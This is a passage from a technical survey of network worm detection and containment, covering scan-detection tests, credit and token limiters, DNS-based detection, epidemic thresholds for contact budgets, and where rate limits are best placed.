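The 96% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the "scanners" were hosts that Jung and colleagues had classed as suspect because at least 80% of their connections failed. They concede that the argument is nearly circular. Better evidence comes from machines that Bro had identified at the two sites from the code of the Code Red or Nimda worm. Of the 83 that had tried at least four addresses, the test flagged 72. The other 11 had tried no more than six addresses, and the test had not yet reached a decision on them.

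False alarms were rare. Of the 33 healthy hosts that the test flagged at LBL, 29 were web crawlers, which follow outdated links, or proxies, which pass on the connections of many users.

### From outside scanners to infected machines

Containing a worm requires monitoring the outgoing connections of a network's own machines. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) adapted the test for this purpose, but the change raised two problems.

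One is that a machine may be healthy for months before a worm infects it. If its last three connections succeeded, the ratio stands at 1/64, and the worm gets seven failures instead of four before the test flags it. Schechter and colleagues solved this by never letting the ratio fall below 1:

new ratio = max(1, old ratio × factor for the latest outcome)

This is provably equivalent to running a fresh test backwards from the latest connection each time, so a long record of good behaviour gives a worm no protection.

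They also chose stricter settings, because the test runs again at every new contact and so has many more chances to go wrong. With success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 0.00005 per test, the upper threshold is 19,800. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3. Nine failures give only 19,683, so the test needs at least ten to reach the threshold.

The other problem is delay, because most failed connections get no answer. Schechter and colleagues waited three seconds before counting a connection as failed. A worm that makes 4,000 scans a second, as Slammer did early on, would send 12,000 in that time. The test therefore needs a limiter to slow the worm during the wait.

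### Credits for successful connections

The limiter that Schechter and colleagues designed assumes that every new connection will fail until an answer arrives. Each machine has a balance of credits:

- It starts with 10 credits.
- Each connection to a new host costs 1 credit.
- Each success earns 2 credits.
- The limiter blocks connections to new hosts while the balance is 0.
- A balance above 10 shrinks by a third every second, but not to less than 10.
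- A machine that has had no credits for four seconds receives one.

A connection that succeeds with probability θ changes the balance by 2θ − 1 on average, so a machine gains credits if more than half of its new connections succeed and loses them if fewer do. A machine that makes 20 new connections a second, all successful, settles at a balance of about 40 credits, whereas a virus throttle would treat it as infected.

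A fast random-scanning worm uses up its ten credits almost immediately. If none of its connection attempts has been answered three seconds later, the test records ten failures and flags the machine, one second before the limiter would have issued another credit. Balances above 10 shrink steadily, which prevents a worm from using a large balance that a web crawler built up on the same machine an hour earlier.

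A browser that opens a page with pictures on 20 new servers also runs out of credits after ten connections, but it has enough for the rest as soon as the first servers answer. The limiter drops blocked requests instead of queueing them, so some pictures may not load until the machine repeats its request.

### Credits compared with the virus throttle

Schechter and colleagues ran both methods on traffic recorded at an internet provider's link to other networks. One record covered about ten hours in April 2003 and 404 active machines, and the other covered 66 minutes in January 2004 and 451 machines. The combined results were:

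| | Sequential test and credits | Virus throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines flagged, out of 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Machines running peer-to-peer programs flagged | 17 | 5 |
| Other healthy machines flagged | 6 | 0 |
| Other healthy machines slowed | 0 | 143 |

The throttle stopped two machines infected with Code Red II after six and seven new contacts, while the test needed ten. But the throttle let two slower web scanners make 102 and 526 contacts, and the test again needed only ten.

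Schechter and colleagues counted a machine as slowed by the throttle only if more than five requests were waiting. The 143 machines that met this test were about one in six. At HP, Twycross and Williamson had rarely seen more than a handful of requests waiting, so ordinary customers of an internet provider seem to have been much harder to throttle than HP's researchers.

The detection rates are less certain. The researchers looked for worms only on machines that at least one method had flagged, so the total of 12 excludes any infection that both methods missed. The zero in the last row may also make the new method look less harmful than it is, because cutting off six healthy machines could do more harm than slowing many others.

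Three of those six machines appear to have been mail servers retrying messages to servers that were down. The other three were browsing the web when a network they were using failed. If an organisation's own internet connection failed, every machine that tried to reach new hosts would look like a scanner, and the test might flag all of them as infected.

An attacker could also cause false alarms deliberately. A web page with dozens of pictures at dead addresses would make each visitor's machine look infected. Schechter and colleagues suggested that users whose machines had been cut off for failed web connections could reconnect them by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

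Failures are weaker evidence where machines and services often appear and disappear, because a healthy host may try an address that worked an hour ago. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot) re-examines the test for this reason. *On the Adaptive Real-Time Detection of Fast-Propagating Network Worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2006) applies the same mathematics to the rate of new contacts, which can reveal a fast worm even if few of its connections fail.

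### Connections without a lookup

Before a browser connects to a server by name, the computer queries a DNS server for the address, and the reply includes how long the address remains valid. A worm that scans random addresses skips this lookup.

Whyte, Kranakis and van Oorschot (2005), in *DNS-based Detection of Scanning Worms in an Enterprise Network*, built a detector that watches the point where a network connects to others. It works in four steps:

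1. It records every address in an incoming DNS reply and deletes the address when its validity expires.
2. It adds any numeric addresses written in web pages, since a browser can follow these without a lookup.
3. It adds a whitelist of exceptions, such as time servers whose addresses are in configuration files.
4. It raises an alert when a machine connects to an address that is on none of these lists.

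The detector can catch a worm on its first scan, at any scan rate, because it does not wait for a reply. If the lists contain 10,000 addresses, a random scan has about a one in 430,000 chance of hitting a listed address and going undetected.

Whyte and colleagues tested the method on a week of traffic from June 2004 at a university research laboratory with 63 internet addresses. They also examined traffic between the laboratory and another department, whose machines set off 74,610 worm alerts. The researchers traced these alerts to the Sasser, Blaster and Gaobot worms on an estimated 195 machines. Another 191 alerts had other causes, and 130 of those came from people or programs scanning for something else.

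The laboratory had no worms but produced 52 alerts. Sixteen came from gaps in the whitelist or a misconfigured router, and the other 36 were false alarms about web connections. In 22 of those 36, a machine reconnected to a server after the address's very short validity period had run out. Treating every address as valid for at least ten minutes would have reduced the false alarms to 14, and requiring a second suspicious connection to a different host would have reduced them to 4.

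Thirty-six false alarms a week is tolerable in a small laboratory. A network a hundred times larger would have 3,600 a week at the same rate, which is too many if each one automatically disconnects a machine. The other department's record contains no such false alarms, but it covers only traffic to and from the laboratory, so it omits nearly all of the department's web browsing.

Both networks also restricted what users could run, which kept their whitelists to seven and four entries. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that on an open network the whitelist might grow until it exempted too much, and they suggest using missing lookups on such networks as one input to a broader detector. A present-day version would have trouble reading addresses in web pages, because most web traffic is now encrypted.

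Email worms need a different rule, because they do look up the mail servers they send to. Whyte and colleagues proposed treating any machine that requests mail-server records as suspicious unless it is a mail server.

### Which sign works better in a limiter?

A limiter can use missing lookups as it uses failures, by restricting only the connections that had no lookup. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) tested several limiters on real traffic and attack records from a sizable network, and examined how each one's main settings affected its performance. As mentioned earlier, DNS-based limiting made substantially fewer errors than the alternatives in these tests.

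The sequential test suggests why. The laboratory that Whyte and colleagues studied had 52 alerts in a week with 18,634 TCP connections, or fewer than 0.3%. Nearly every random scan lacks a lookup, so a single missing lookup would multiply the likelihood ratio by more than 300, compared with 3 or 4 for a failed connection. One missing lookup would cross Jung and colleagues' threshold of 99, and two would cross Schechter and colleagues' threshold of 19,800.

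This calculation is rough. False alarms tend to come in groups, as when a browser keeps returning to the same server, so two missing lookups are weaker evidence than multiplying the numbers implies. The figure of 300 also depends on the whitelist and would be much lower on a network full of peer-to-peer programs. But missing lookups have another advantage, because a limiter can detect one before the packet leaves, whereas it has to let a connection attempt through to detect whether it fails.

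The ranking might not hold on every network. Stafford and Li, in *Behavior-based Worm Detectors Compared*, measured six detectors across several environments and found that the choice of traffic record significantly affected the results. An operator would therefore need to test a limiter on local traffic before letting it block anything.

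## How small must a host's contact budget be to stop an epidemic?

A virus throttle limits how fast a machine can contact new hosts but not how many it contacts in total, so by itself it only delays a worm that scans once a second. A scan budget limits how many different addresses a machine may contact, at any speed, before somebody checks it. If the budget is low enough, each infected machine infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out.

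### The branching process

*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) calculates how low the cap has to be. The logistic equation gives only the average course of an outbreak, which is a poor guide while few machines are infected and chance has a large effect. The paper instead uses a branching process, which follows the outbreak by generations. The first infected machine is generation zero, the machines it infects are generation one, and so on.

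Suppose each infected machine scans M random addresses and then stops. If N of the 2^32 addresses belong to vulnerable machines, each scan finds one with probability p = N/2^32, so an infected machine finds R = Mp victims on average.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one machine eventually dies out. For that to happen, each of the M scans must either miss, which has probability 1 − p, or start a branch that itself dies out, which has probability pq. Therefore

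q = (1 − p + pq)^M

One solution is always q = 1. If Mp is 1 or less, there is no other solution between 0 and 1, and the outbreak is certain to die out. If Mp is more than 1, a second, smaller solution appears, and that one is the true probability. At Mp = 1.2, for example, q is about 0.69, so roughly three outbreaks in ten take off. The largest budget that guarantees extinction is

M = 1/p = 2^32/N

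For Code Red's 360,000 vulnerable machines, this is 11,930 different addresses. For Slammer, Sellke and colleagues assumed 120,000 vulnerable machines, which gives 35,791.

The worm's speed does not appear in the formula. A machine that makes 6 scans a second uses up a budget of 11,930 in 33 minutes. At Slammer's early average of 4,000 scans a second, it would take three seconds, and at one scan a minute, more than eight days. In each case the machine infects one other on average before it has to stop. A worm that scans slowly enough to avoid a throttle's alarm, or that goes quiet for days at a time, takes longer to use up the budget but infects no more machines with it.

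### How large an outbreak gets before it dies out

An outbreak that is certain to die out can still infect many machines first. One seed, meaning a machine infected at the start, leads on average to R infections in the first generation, R² in the second and so on. The average total is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

With a budget of 10,000, R is about 0.84 and one seed leads to about 6 infections in all, counting itself. The total rises steeply as the budget approaches 11,930:

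| Budget (M) | R | Average infections from one seed | Chance that the seed infects nobody | Upper limit in 95% of outbreaks with ten seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 66% | 27 |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 53% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 6.2 | 43% | 150 |
| 11,500 | 0.96 | 28 | 38% | – |

The last column comes from Sellke and colleagues, who also derived the full distribution. Because p is tiny and M is large, the number of victims per machine is very nearly a Poisson variable, and the probability that s seeds lead to exactly k infections in total is

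(s/k) × e^(−kR) × (kR)^(k−s) / (k−s)!

The distribution of the total number of infected hosts has a long tail. With ten seeds and a budget of 10,000, the average total is 62 and the standard deviation is about 44. A smaller budget also ends the outbreak in fewer generations. Starting from one seed, a budget of 5,000 gives a 95% chance that there is no fourth generation. With a budget of 10,000, the chance that a given generation doesn't occur reaches 95% only at the eleventh.

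Sellke and colleagues simulated Code Red 1,000 times with ten initially infected machines and a budget of 10,000 scans per machine, and the total number of infections closely matched the formula. In one run, about 300 machines were infected, but never more than 30 were active at once, because each one stopped after its 10,000th scan. Another run ended with 55 infected. The simulation used the theory's assumptions that the worm picks addresses uniformly at random and that the cap applies to every machine, so the match confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how well those assumptions describe a real network.

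### How many addresses normal hosts contact

The proposed scheme works in cycles of about a month:

1. A counter on each host records how many different addresses the host has contacted.
2. A host that reaches M leaves the network for a thorough check, and returns with its counter at zero.
3. At the end of the cycle, administrators check the remaining hosts one by one and reset their counters too.

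A budget of 10,000 new addresses a month averages one every 4.3 minutes, which is hundreds of times stricter than the virus throttle's limit of one a second. But a host may draw on its budget in bursts, so a web page that loads from 20 new servers uses up 20 addresses without delaying the user.

To find out whether normal hosts would stay within the budget, Sellke and colleagues used a 30-day record of connections from 1,645 hosts at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In that month, 97% of the hosts contacted fewer than 100 different addresses. Only six contacted more than 1,000, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so none would have used up a budget of 5,000.

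That record is weak evidence about a network in 2005, let alone a later one. Paxson's *LBL-CONN-7* dates it to September and October 1993, when hardly anyone used the web. It also covers only TCP connections between the laboratory and the outside world, whereas an office computer makes most of its contacts inside its own network.

*A First Look at Modern Enterprise Traffic*, by Pang, Allman and colleagues, reports newer measurements from the same laboratory over much shorter periods. In one-hour recordings from December 2004 and January 2005, over 90% of hosts communicated with at most a couple of dozen others. Some, mainly busy servers such as mail servers, communicated with scores or hundreds.

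Multiplying an hour's count up to a month overstates the number of different addresses a host contacts, because hosts return to many of the same ones. Even if every contact were new, a host making 24 an hour for 20 eight-hour days would reach 3,840 addresses. A mail server with 200 new contacts an hour would use up a budget of 5,000 in 25 hours. The laboratory also ran two scanners to look for vulnerable machines, and any budget would have to exempt those. The evidence suggests that a few thousand addresses a month was enough for most machines at that site, but that its busiest servers would need a larger budget or an exemption. A worm could also spread more effectively from those servers.

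### A rate limit combined with cleaning

A rate limit can also push R below 1 if people clean infected machines soon enough. A machine limited to c scans a second, and cleaned after an average of τ seconds, makes cτ scans in its infected life. So

R = cτp

and the outbreak dies out if cτ is at most 1/p. The cleaning deadline and the rate limit together act as a scan budget.

A Code Red machine limited to one new contact a second would find a victim every 11,930 seconds, or 3.3 hours. The outbreak would die out only if owners cleaned infected machines within that time on average.

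Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006), in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms*, proved the same threshold for any pattern of detection times, and only the average time matters. They also showed how to find the growth rate above the threshold. In the simplest case, where an infected machine has the same chance of being cleaned in every hour, the growth rate is K − 1/τ, where K is the rate at which one machine finds victims. For Code Red at one scan a second, this gives:

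| Average time until cleaning | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.60 | Dies out after about 2.5 infections per seed |
| 3 hours | 0.91 | Dies out after about 11 infections per seed |
| 4 hours | 1.2 | Doubles every 13 hours |
| 6 hours | 1.8 | Doubles every 5.1 hours |
| 24 hours | 7.2 | Doubles every 2.7 hours |
| Never | – | Doubles every 2.3 hours |

An average of 3.3 hours is hard to achieve when a worm appears at night or on a weekend. One machine that goes unnoticed for a day infects about seven others, so a few neglected machines can offset a lot of prompt work elsewhere.

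A contact budget slightly above the threshold can still help. Ganesh and colleagues point out that a growing outbreak may stay small for the days they expect it to take to write and distribute a patch. If infected machines are cleaned after four hours on average, a rate-limited worm that starts on one machine would lead to about 65 infections in two days, compared with more than 80% of the 360,000 machines if none are cleaned.

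The original virus throttle also removes infected machines from the epidemic, because it cuts off any machine whose queue is full. Ganesh and colleagues calculate that on a machine making no other new connections, Code Red, at 6 scans a second, gets 20 scans out before the throttle stops it, giving an R of 0.002. The throttle holds R below 1 for any worm faster than about 1.01 scans a second. Containing a slower worm depends on how quickly a person notices it.

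Ganesh and colleagues proposed a limiter, Max-Failure, that allows a slow worm fewer scans. Each machine has a pool of B tokens that refills at a fixed rate λ. A connection attempt takes one token and returns it if the other machine answers, so at most B + λt attempts can fail in any period of length t. Nearly all random scans fail and use up tokens, while a healthy host loses very few. With a pool of 100 and one new token a minute (both figures are made up for this report), an outbreak of Code Red would die out if owners cleaned infected machines within an average of eight days, which an ordinary IT department could do.

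### If more machines are vulnerable than expected

The budget depends on N, the number of vulnerable machines, which nobody knows before the worm appears. The early-warning filter can estimate N once an outbreak is under way, but the budget has to be in place from the start. If a million machines shared the flaw, the budget would have to be 4,295 or less, about as many as the laboratory's busiest host contacted in 1993. With ten million machines, it would have to be 429 or less.

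Even the figure for Code Red is uncertain. Sellke and colleagues used the number of infected machines as the number of vulnerable ones, which they acknowledge is a lower bound. If the two-factor model is right and Code Red infected only about 60% of the vulnerable machines, N was about 600,000 and the largest safe budget was 7,158. The paper's main example, a budget of 10,000, would then have given R = 1.4, though a budget of 5,000 would still have kept R at 0.7.

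A model that Stuart Staniford published in 2004 gives the consequences of setting the cap too high. Staniford studied enterprise networks, the internal networks of large organisations, in which every machine has a device that lets a fixed number of scans out before blocking it. Omote, Shimoyama and Torii, in *A Combinatorics Proliferation Model to Determine the Timing for Blocking Scanning Malware*, summarise the result. If a share a of the vulnerable machines eventually catches the worm, then

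1 − a = e^(−Ra)

The left side is the share of vulnerable machines that escape infection. The right side is the probability that a given machine escapes every scan that the infected machines make before the devices block them. Below R = 1, the only solution is a = 0. Above R = 1, the infected share a rises quickly, to 18% at R = 1.1, 51% at R = 1.4 and 80% at R = 2. A budget 40% above the threshold would therefore leave about half of the vulnerable machines uninfected, provided that the infected ones do stop scanning once blocked.

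Omote and colleagues thought an organisation should aim for no more than a few infections. Their model also gives 1/(1 − R) as the average total number of infections. Keeping that average to two, including the first machine, requires an R of at most a half. The cap should therefore be half the epidemic threshold, or just under 6,000 addresses for a worm like Code Red. This cap would also prevent an epidemic if N were up to twice the estimate, although outbreaks would then be much larger.

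### Dense networks

A worm can also direct its scans at the network it is already in, where vulnerable machines may be thousands of times more common than on the internet as a whole. In Staniford's model, p is the density of vulnerable machines in the organisation's network multiplied by the probability that a scan goes there, and the worm's author can raise that probability at will.

Weaver, Staniford and Paxson (2004), in *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms*, give the example of 256 vulnerable machines spread over a /16 network of 65,536 addresses. If half of a worm's scans go to that network, one in 512 finds a vulnerable machine. Omote and colleagues describe the Sasser worm as sending a quarter of its scans to addresses in the same /16. The table applies these preferences to the example network and adds HP's 16-machine test for comparison:

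| Worm and network | Scans per victim, and largest safe budget | Time to use it up at one scan a second |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red on the whole internet | 11,930 | 3.3 hours |
| Sasser's preferences, 256 vulnerable machines in a /16 | about 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| Half of scans local, same network | 512 | 8.5 minutes |
| All scans local, same network | 256 | 4.3 minutes |
| HP's test network, all scans local | about 16 | 16 seconds |

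The last column also shows how quickly, on average, someone would have to clean an infected machine under a limit of one new contact a second. No person could work that fast in any of the local cases. Weaver and colleagues calculate that the worm with half of its scans local would double about every 8.5 minutes and infect the whole organisation in under two hours. Their 8.5-minute figure is again 1/K, and the true doubling time is about 6 minutes. Lowering the limit to one scan a minute would stretch the doubling time to hours, which would give people a chance to notice.

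A monthly budget of 5,000 contacts would not stop such a worm, because each infected machine could find ten or twenty victims before using it up, if that many were left. The safe budget is 256, and 97% of the Berkeley hosts used less than that in a month. But that data is from 1993 and excludes internal contacts, which are the ones that matter here.

One remedy is to spread the machines across more addresses. Weaver and colleagues suggest giving each computer a random address from a private /8 block, which has 16.8 million addresses. An organisation with 65,536 vulnerable workstations would then have one per 256 addresses. The same workstations would completely fill a /16 block, where every scan would succeed. The other remedy is to block scanning hosts sooner. Their detector, a simplified form of the sequential test on failed connections, blocks a host after fewer than 10 scans. At a density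 of 1 in 256, that holds R to about 0.04, and even on HP's test network R would be about 0.6.

This works only if the worm scans fast enough to trigger the detector. Ganesh and colleagues modeled the problem as a game in which the detector's designer picks a rule and the worm's author then picks the scan rate at which the worm spreads best under that rule. In simulations based on traffic from 600 corporate hosts, a slow worm scanning at that rate still infected a significant fraction of the network when each host judged only its own traffic, but it spread less when the hosts pooled their evidence.

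For worms that prefer local addresses, the journal version of *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2008) caps only scans to unused addresses. Healthy hosts rarely contact such addresses, so this cap can be far lower than one on all contacts. It does not limit scans that reach a real machine, so it works best on a network with many unused addresses.

### Many seeds, and resets

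Below the threshold, each seed starts its own small outbreak, and the total number of infections grows in proportion to the number of seeds. With a budget of 10,000, ten seeds lead to about 62 infections and a thousand to about 6,200. An attacker with a botnet or a list of known targets can therefore infect many machines even though R stays at 0.84, but has to seed about one in six of those infections.

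Resets are a more serious weakness. Sellke and colleagues present the scheme as one that contains a worm without having to detect it, but a host that uses up its budget gets a fresh one after passing a check, and that check does have to detect the worm. If it finds an infection with probability d, an infected machine uses 1/d budgets on average before someone removes it, and

R = Mp/d

To keep R below 1 against Code Red, the check would have to catch more than 84% of infections with a budget of 10,000 contacts, or more than 42% with a budget of 5,000. A check for known signatures might catch almost none on the first day of a new worm. Operators could avoid relying on the check by reinstalling every host that reaches the limit from a clean copy, but the amount of work would depend on how many healthy hosts reach it.

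The checks at the end of the month matter just as much. If administrators only set the counters back to zero, each infected machine can start a new outbreak. With a budget of 10,000, the number of infected machines would grow about sixfold every month, and a single infection could reach most of the 360,000 vulnerable machines in around eight months. With a budget of 5,000, that would take about two years. Without removal, the budget is just a very strict rate limit. The budget also has to apply to every vulnerable machine, and Sellke and colleagues concede that the scheme may need universal deployment.

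## Should limits sit on hosts, edge routers or the backbone?

A limit can run on each host, on the edge router that connects an office or campus to the internet, or on the backbone (the large providers' networks that carry traffic between other networks). The choice largely determines how many infected machines the limit covers, and an outbreak can continue even if the limit misses only a small share of them.

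### When some machines have no limit

Suppose that a fraction q of the vulnerable machines have a limiter, which cuts their scan rate from s to r. A worm that scans at random infects limited and unlimited machines in proportion to their numbers, so the average scan rate of an infected machine is (1 − q)s + qr. Early growth is proportional to this average. Dividing by s gives the factor by which the limiters change the growth rate:

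(1 − q) + qr/s

Doubling time grows by the inverse of this factor. For Slammer, r/s is practically zero, so limiting 90% of machines cuts growth to a tenth. The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds becomes 85 seconds, and the corrected figure of about 6 seconds becomes about a minute. The table uses the corrected doubling times and a limit of one new contact a second:

| Machines with a limiter | Code Red doubles every | Slammer doubles every |
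|---|---|---|
| None | 23 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 75% | 1 hour | 24 seconds |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 1 minute |
| 99% | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| All | 2.3 hours | 11 hours |

Against Slammer, installing rate limits on the first 90% of machines slows the worm tenfold, and installing them on the last 10% slows it by a further factor of several hundred. The last few installations matter much less against Code Red, which was slow enough that rate-limited machines still contributed to its spread.

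Partial coverage has the same effect on the epidemic threshold. If owners take a day on average to clean a machine, a machine infected with Code Red and without a rate limiter infects about 43 others early in the outbreak. Even if machines with limiters infected no others, about 98% of machines would need limiters to bring R below 1.

### What a limiter can observe

| | Host | Edge router | Backbone |
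|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic it can observe | Every connection attempt, and the program responsible | Traffic entering or leaving the site | Traffic between networks |
| Whom an outbound limit protects | Every other machine | Machines outside the site | Machines on the far side of the provider's routers |
| Who pays | The machine's owner | The site or its provider | Large providers |
| Can an infected machine switch it off? | Yes, if the worm has full control | Only by breaking into the router | Only by breaking into the router |

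Limits on the host can use the most information. Zeng, Hu and colleagues propose a separate limit for each process (running program), because a single limit for the whole machine hampers programs that use the network heavily and still fails to contain worms effectively. Software on the host can also detect the break-in itself. Vigilante, a system by Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, tracks data from incoming messages through a vulnerable program and blocks unsafe uses of that data. A router has no comparable information about the flaw a worm exploits.

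A router can compare incoming and outgoing traffic. If a machine receives connections on one port and then starts connecting to many other machines on the same port, it may well be infected with a worm. *Detecting Early Worm Propagation through Packet Matching* (Chen and Heidemann, 2004) describes a detector that looks for this pattern and needs neither the worm's code nor a profile of normal traffic. In simulations, it detected a worm in about four seconds and protected more than 99% of hosts.

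One edge router can also cover hundreds of machines that nobody manages centrally, but it receives none of the traffic between them. In the earlier example, a site has 65,536 addresses and 256 vulnerable machines, and half of a worm's scans stay inside. At six scans a second, an infected machine there finds a local victim every 85 seconds on average. A limit on each host would slow this local spread, but a limit at the edge or on the backbone would not.

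### Limits on the backbone

*Dynamic Quarantine of Internet Worms* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2004) used mathematical models and simulations to compare rate limits on hosts, edge routers and backbone routers. Limits on hosts or edge routers slowed a worm in proportion to how many hosts or routers had them, while limits on backbone routers worked about as well as a limiter on every host whose traffic they covered. The ranking was the same when the models included patching and clean-up during the outbreak.

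The backbone's advantage is that a limiter on one router covers every scanner whose packets cross it, while a limiter on a host covers only that host. The researchers also found, from campus network traffic records, that a limit would have interfered very little with legitimate use while significantly slowing two worms in the records. That supports limits on a campus network, but it doesn't establish that a backbone router could apply one to millions of senders without harming them.

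Jamil and Chen found that an outbreak slows exponentially as the share of protected hosts rises, which seems to conflict with the earlier result for hosts. The two results may measure different things. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines at time t is proportional to e^(Kt), and K falls linearly as that share rises, so the number of machines infected by a given time falls exponentially.

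Network operators objected to filtering on the backbone for practical reasons. When a participant on their mailing list said in January 2004 that a virus was melting down networks, Pete (2004) replied that if the dial-up servers were overloaded, the operator should block the packets at those servers and leave everyone else's traffic alone.

### How fast, and on how many networks?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, asked what any system that blocks worm traffic would have to achieve. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten scans a second from each infected one, and compared two methods:

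- Address blocking drops all packets from machines on a list of known infected addresses. Every new infection needs a new entry.
- Content filtering drops packets that match a signature of the worm. One entry covers every copy.

During Code Red, some sites had set up content filters by hand, which let them block the worm and still run a public web server.

Chance makes some outbreaks much faster than others. After four hours, the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but the 95th percentile across outbreaks was 80%. Moore and colleagues therefore counted a defence as fully effective only if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of outbreaks.

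When every uninfected machine took part, address blocking met this standard if it reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering met it if it reacted within two hours. A machine making ten scans a second takes about 20 minutes to find a victim, so the limit for address blocking corresponds to the epidemic threshold, where each infected machine infects one other on average. Content filtering can react later because it only has to react once to end the whole outbreak.

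Faster worms leave much less time to respond. At 100 scans a second, limiting infections to 10% required address blocking within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 scans a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes, and Slammer averaged about 4,000 scans a second.

Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. They placed 338,652 actual Code Red victims among the 11,582 separately run networks listed in the internet's routing table on the day of the outbreak. In one set of simulations, a randomly chosen share of these networks filtered the traffic entering and leaving their customers' sites. In the other, the best-connected providers filtered everything that crossed their routers, including traffic between other networks.

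The table shows what share of the paths between vulnerable machines each arrangement covers. The last column applies the partial-deployment formula to Slammer, on the generous assumption that a covered path carries no scans at all:

| Who filters | Paths covered | Slammer doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of customer networks | 34.0% | 9 seconds |
| 50% of customer networks | 56.6% | 14 seconds |
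| 75% of customer networks | 74.6% | 23 seconds |
| 10 best-connected providers | 88.3% | 50 seconds |
| 20 best-connected providers | 95.0% | 2 minutes |
| 40 best-connected providers | 98.2% | 5 minutes |
| 100 best-connected providers | 98.9% | 9 minutes |
| Every network | 99.3% | 14 minutes |

The top 10 providers cover more internet paths than three-quarters of all customer networks do. In a simulation of Code Red where content filtering began after two hours, the worm still infected over 25% of vulnerable hosts when 75% of customer networks filtered. It infected less than half of them when the top 20 providers filtered instead, and less than 5% when the top 40 did.

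Even filters in the top 100 networks could not contain a much faster worm. At 60 scans a second it infected 10% of vulnerable machines, and at 100 scans a second it infected 18%, even when the filters reacted in less than a second. The worm kept spreading over the paths that the filters didn't cover. Moore and colleagues put these at 0.3% of paths between networks and 1.1% of paths between individual machines. The second figure is higher, probably because many pairs of machines are inside the same network.

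That also means the last column of the table overstates later growth. If uncovered paths are mostly local, a worm that spreads over them soon runs out of nearby victims. But each network it has already entered remains exposed, which is a reason to add limits inside networks as well.

### Containment inside a network

Weaver and colleagues designed their scan detector to contain worms within small parts of an organisation's network. They divide the network into cells, which can be as small as a single machine. A worm can spread freely inside a cell, but a device between the cells blocks any machine that appears to be scanning. Small cells work best, so the researchers wanted the detector in the switches closest to users' computers.

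They rejected host software because viruses and email worms were already disabling antivirus programs. They also wanted the device in front of every machine, because a single infected machine without one, scanning ten addresses a second, could scan all 65,536 of a site's addresses in under two hours.

The device keeps a counter for each machine:

1. A connection attempt adds 1.
2. If the other machine answers, the device subtracts 2, so a successful connection lowers the counter by 1 overall.
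3. Once a minute, a counter above zero falls by 1.
4. At 10, the device blocks new outgoing connections. The machine can still continue existing TCP connections and accept new ones, so a false alarm does less damage.

The counter cannot fall below −20. A machine with a long record of successful connections could therefore make about 30 failed scans before the device blocked it, three times as many as a machine starting from zero.

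Network hardware has little time to keep these records. In the time a gigabit link takes to send the smallest packet, the device can access ordinary memory only eight times, or four times per packet if it monitors both directions. Weaver and colleagues therefore used small, fixed-size tables, totaling 5 MB, in which two connections sometimes share an entry. A shared entry can make a failed connection look successful, so the device misses some scans but raises no extra alarms. When one table is 20% full, the device misses about one scan in five.

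The researchers tested the design on 72 minutes of traffic between Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 6,000 hosts and the internet. Three of the laboratory's machines went above 10, all because of harmless programs or a misconfiguration. On the same traffic, a virus throttle with a working set of eight would have stopped three DNS servers and noticeably delayed a mail server and four other machines. Both methods did well, but the researchers had no recording of traffic inside an organisation, where they wanted to use the device.

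The devices can also share alarms. If X machines are already blocked elsewhere in the organisation, each device multiplies its threshold by (1 − θ)^X, where θ is very small. With θ = 0.0003, a thousand blocked machines lower the threshold from 10 to 7.4, and five thousand lower it to 2.2.

Weaver and colleagues simulated this on a network of 131,072 addresses divided into 512 cells, with a worm that aimed half of its scans inside its own cell. An infected machine that sends ten scans aims about five inside its cell, so it infects one other machine on average (R = 1) when a fifth of the addresses are vulnerable. Sharing alarms hardly changed that threshold, because there are too few alarms to share below it. Above the threshold, sharing alarms greatly reduced the proportion of vulnerable machines that became infected.

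The simulation assumed that alarms arrive instantly. Sharing alarms also creates a danger that Weaver and colleagues call cooperative collapse, in which false alarms lower the thresholds, which causes more false alarms, until the devices block most of the organisation's traffic. An attacker who controls machines in several cells could start this deliberately.

Blocking a host only briefly reduces the harm from each false alarm. *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, by Zou, Gong and Towsley, uses the term "dynamic quarantine" for blocking a host as soon as its behaviour looks suspicious and releasing it after a short time. If a detector repeatedly flagged each infected machine after one second of scanning and blocked it for ten seconds, the worm would grow at about an eleventh of its normal rate. A healthy machine would be blocked for ten seconds per false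 alarm.

### Who benefits from an outbound limit?

An owner who installs an outbound limiter accepts its delays and false alarms, but almost all the benefit goes to other people. If 360,000 machines are vulnerable, adding a limiter to one more of them reduces a worm's early growth by less than one part in 360,000.

Internet providers may also have little incentive to throttle worms. A participant in *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a 2003 thread on the North American network operators' mailing list (NANOG), said that Slammer and Blaster had very little effect on the major backbones but severely congested some of the smaller links between providers and customers. The providers best placed to stop a worm therefore suffered least from it. Another participant pointed out that providers who charge by the amount of traffic don't want to limit customers' bandwidth to protect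 the core.

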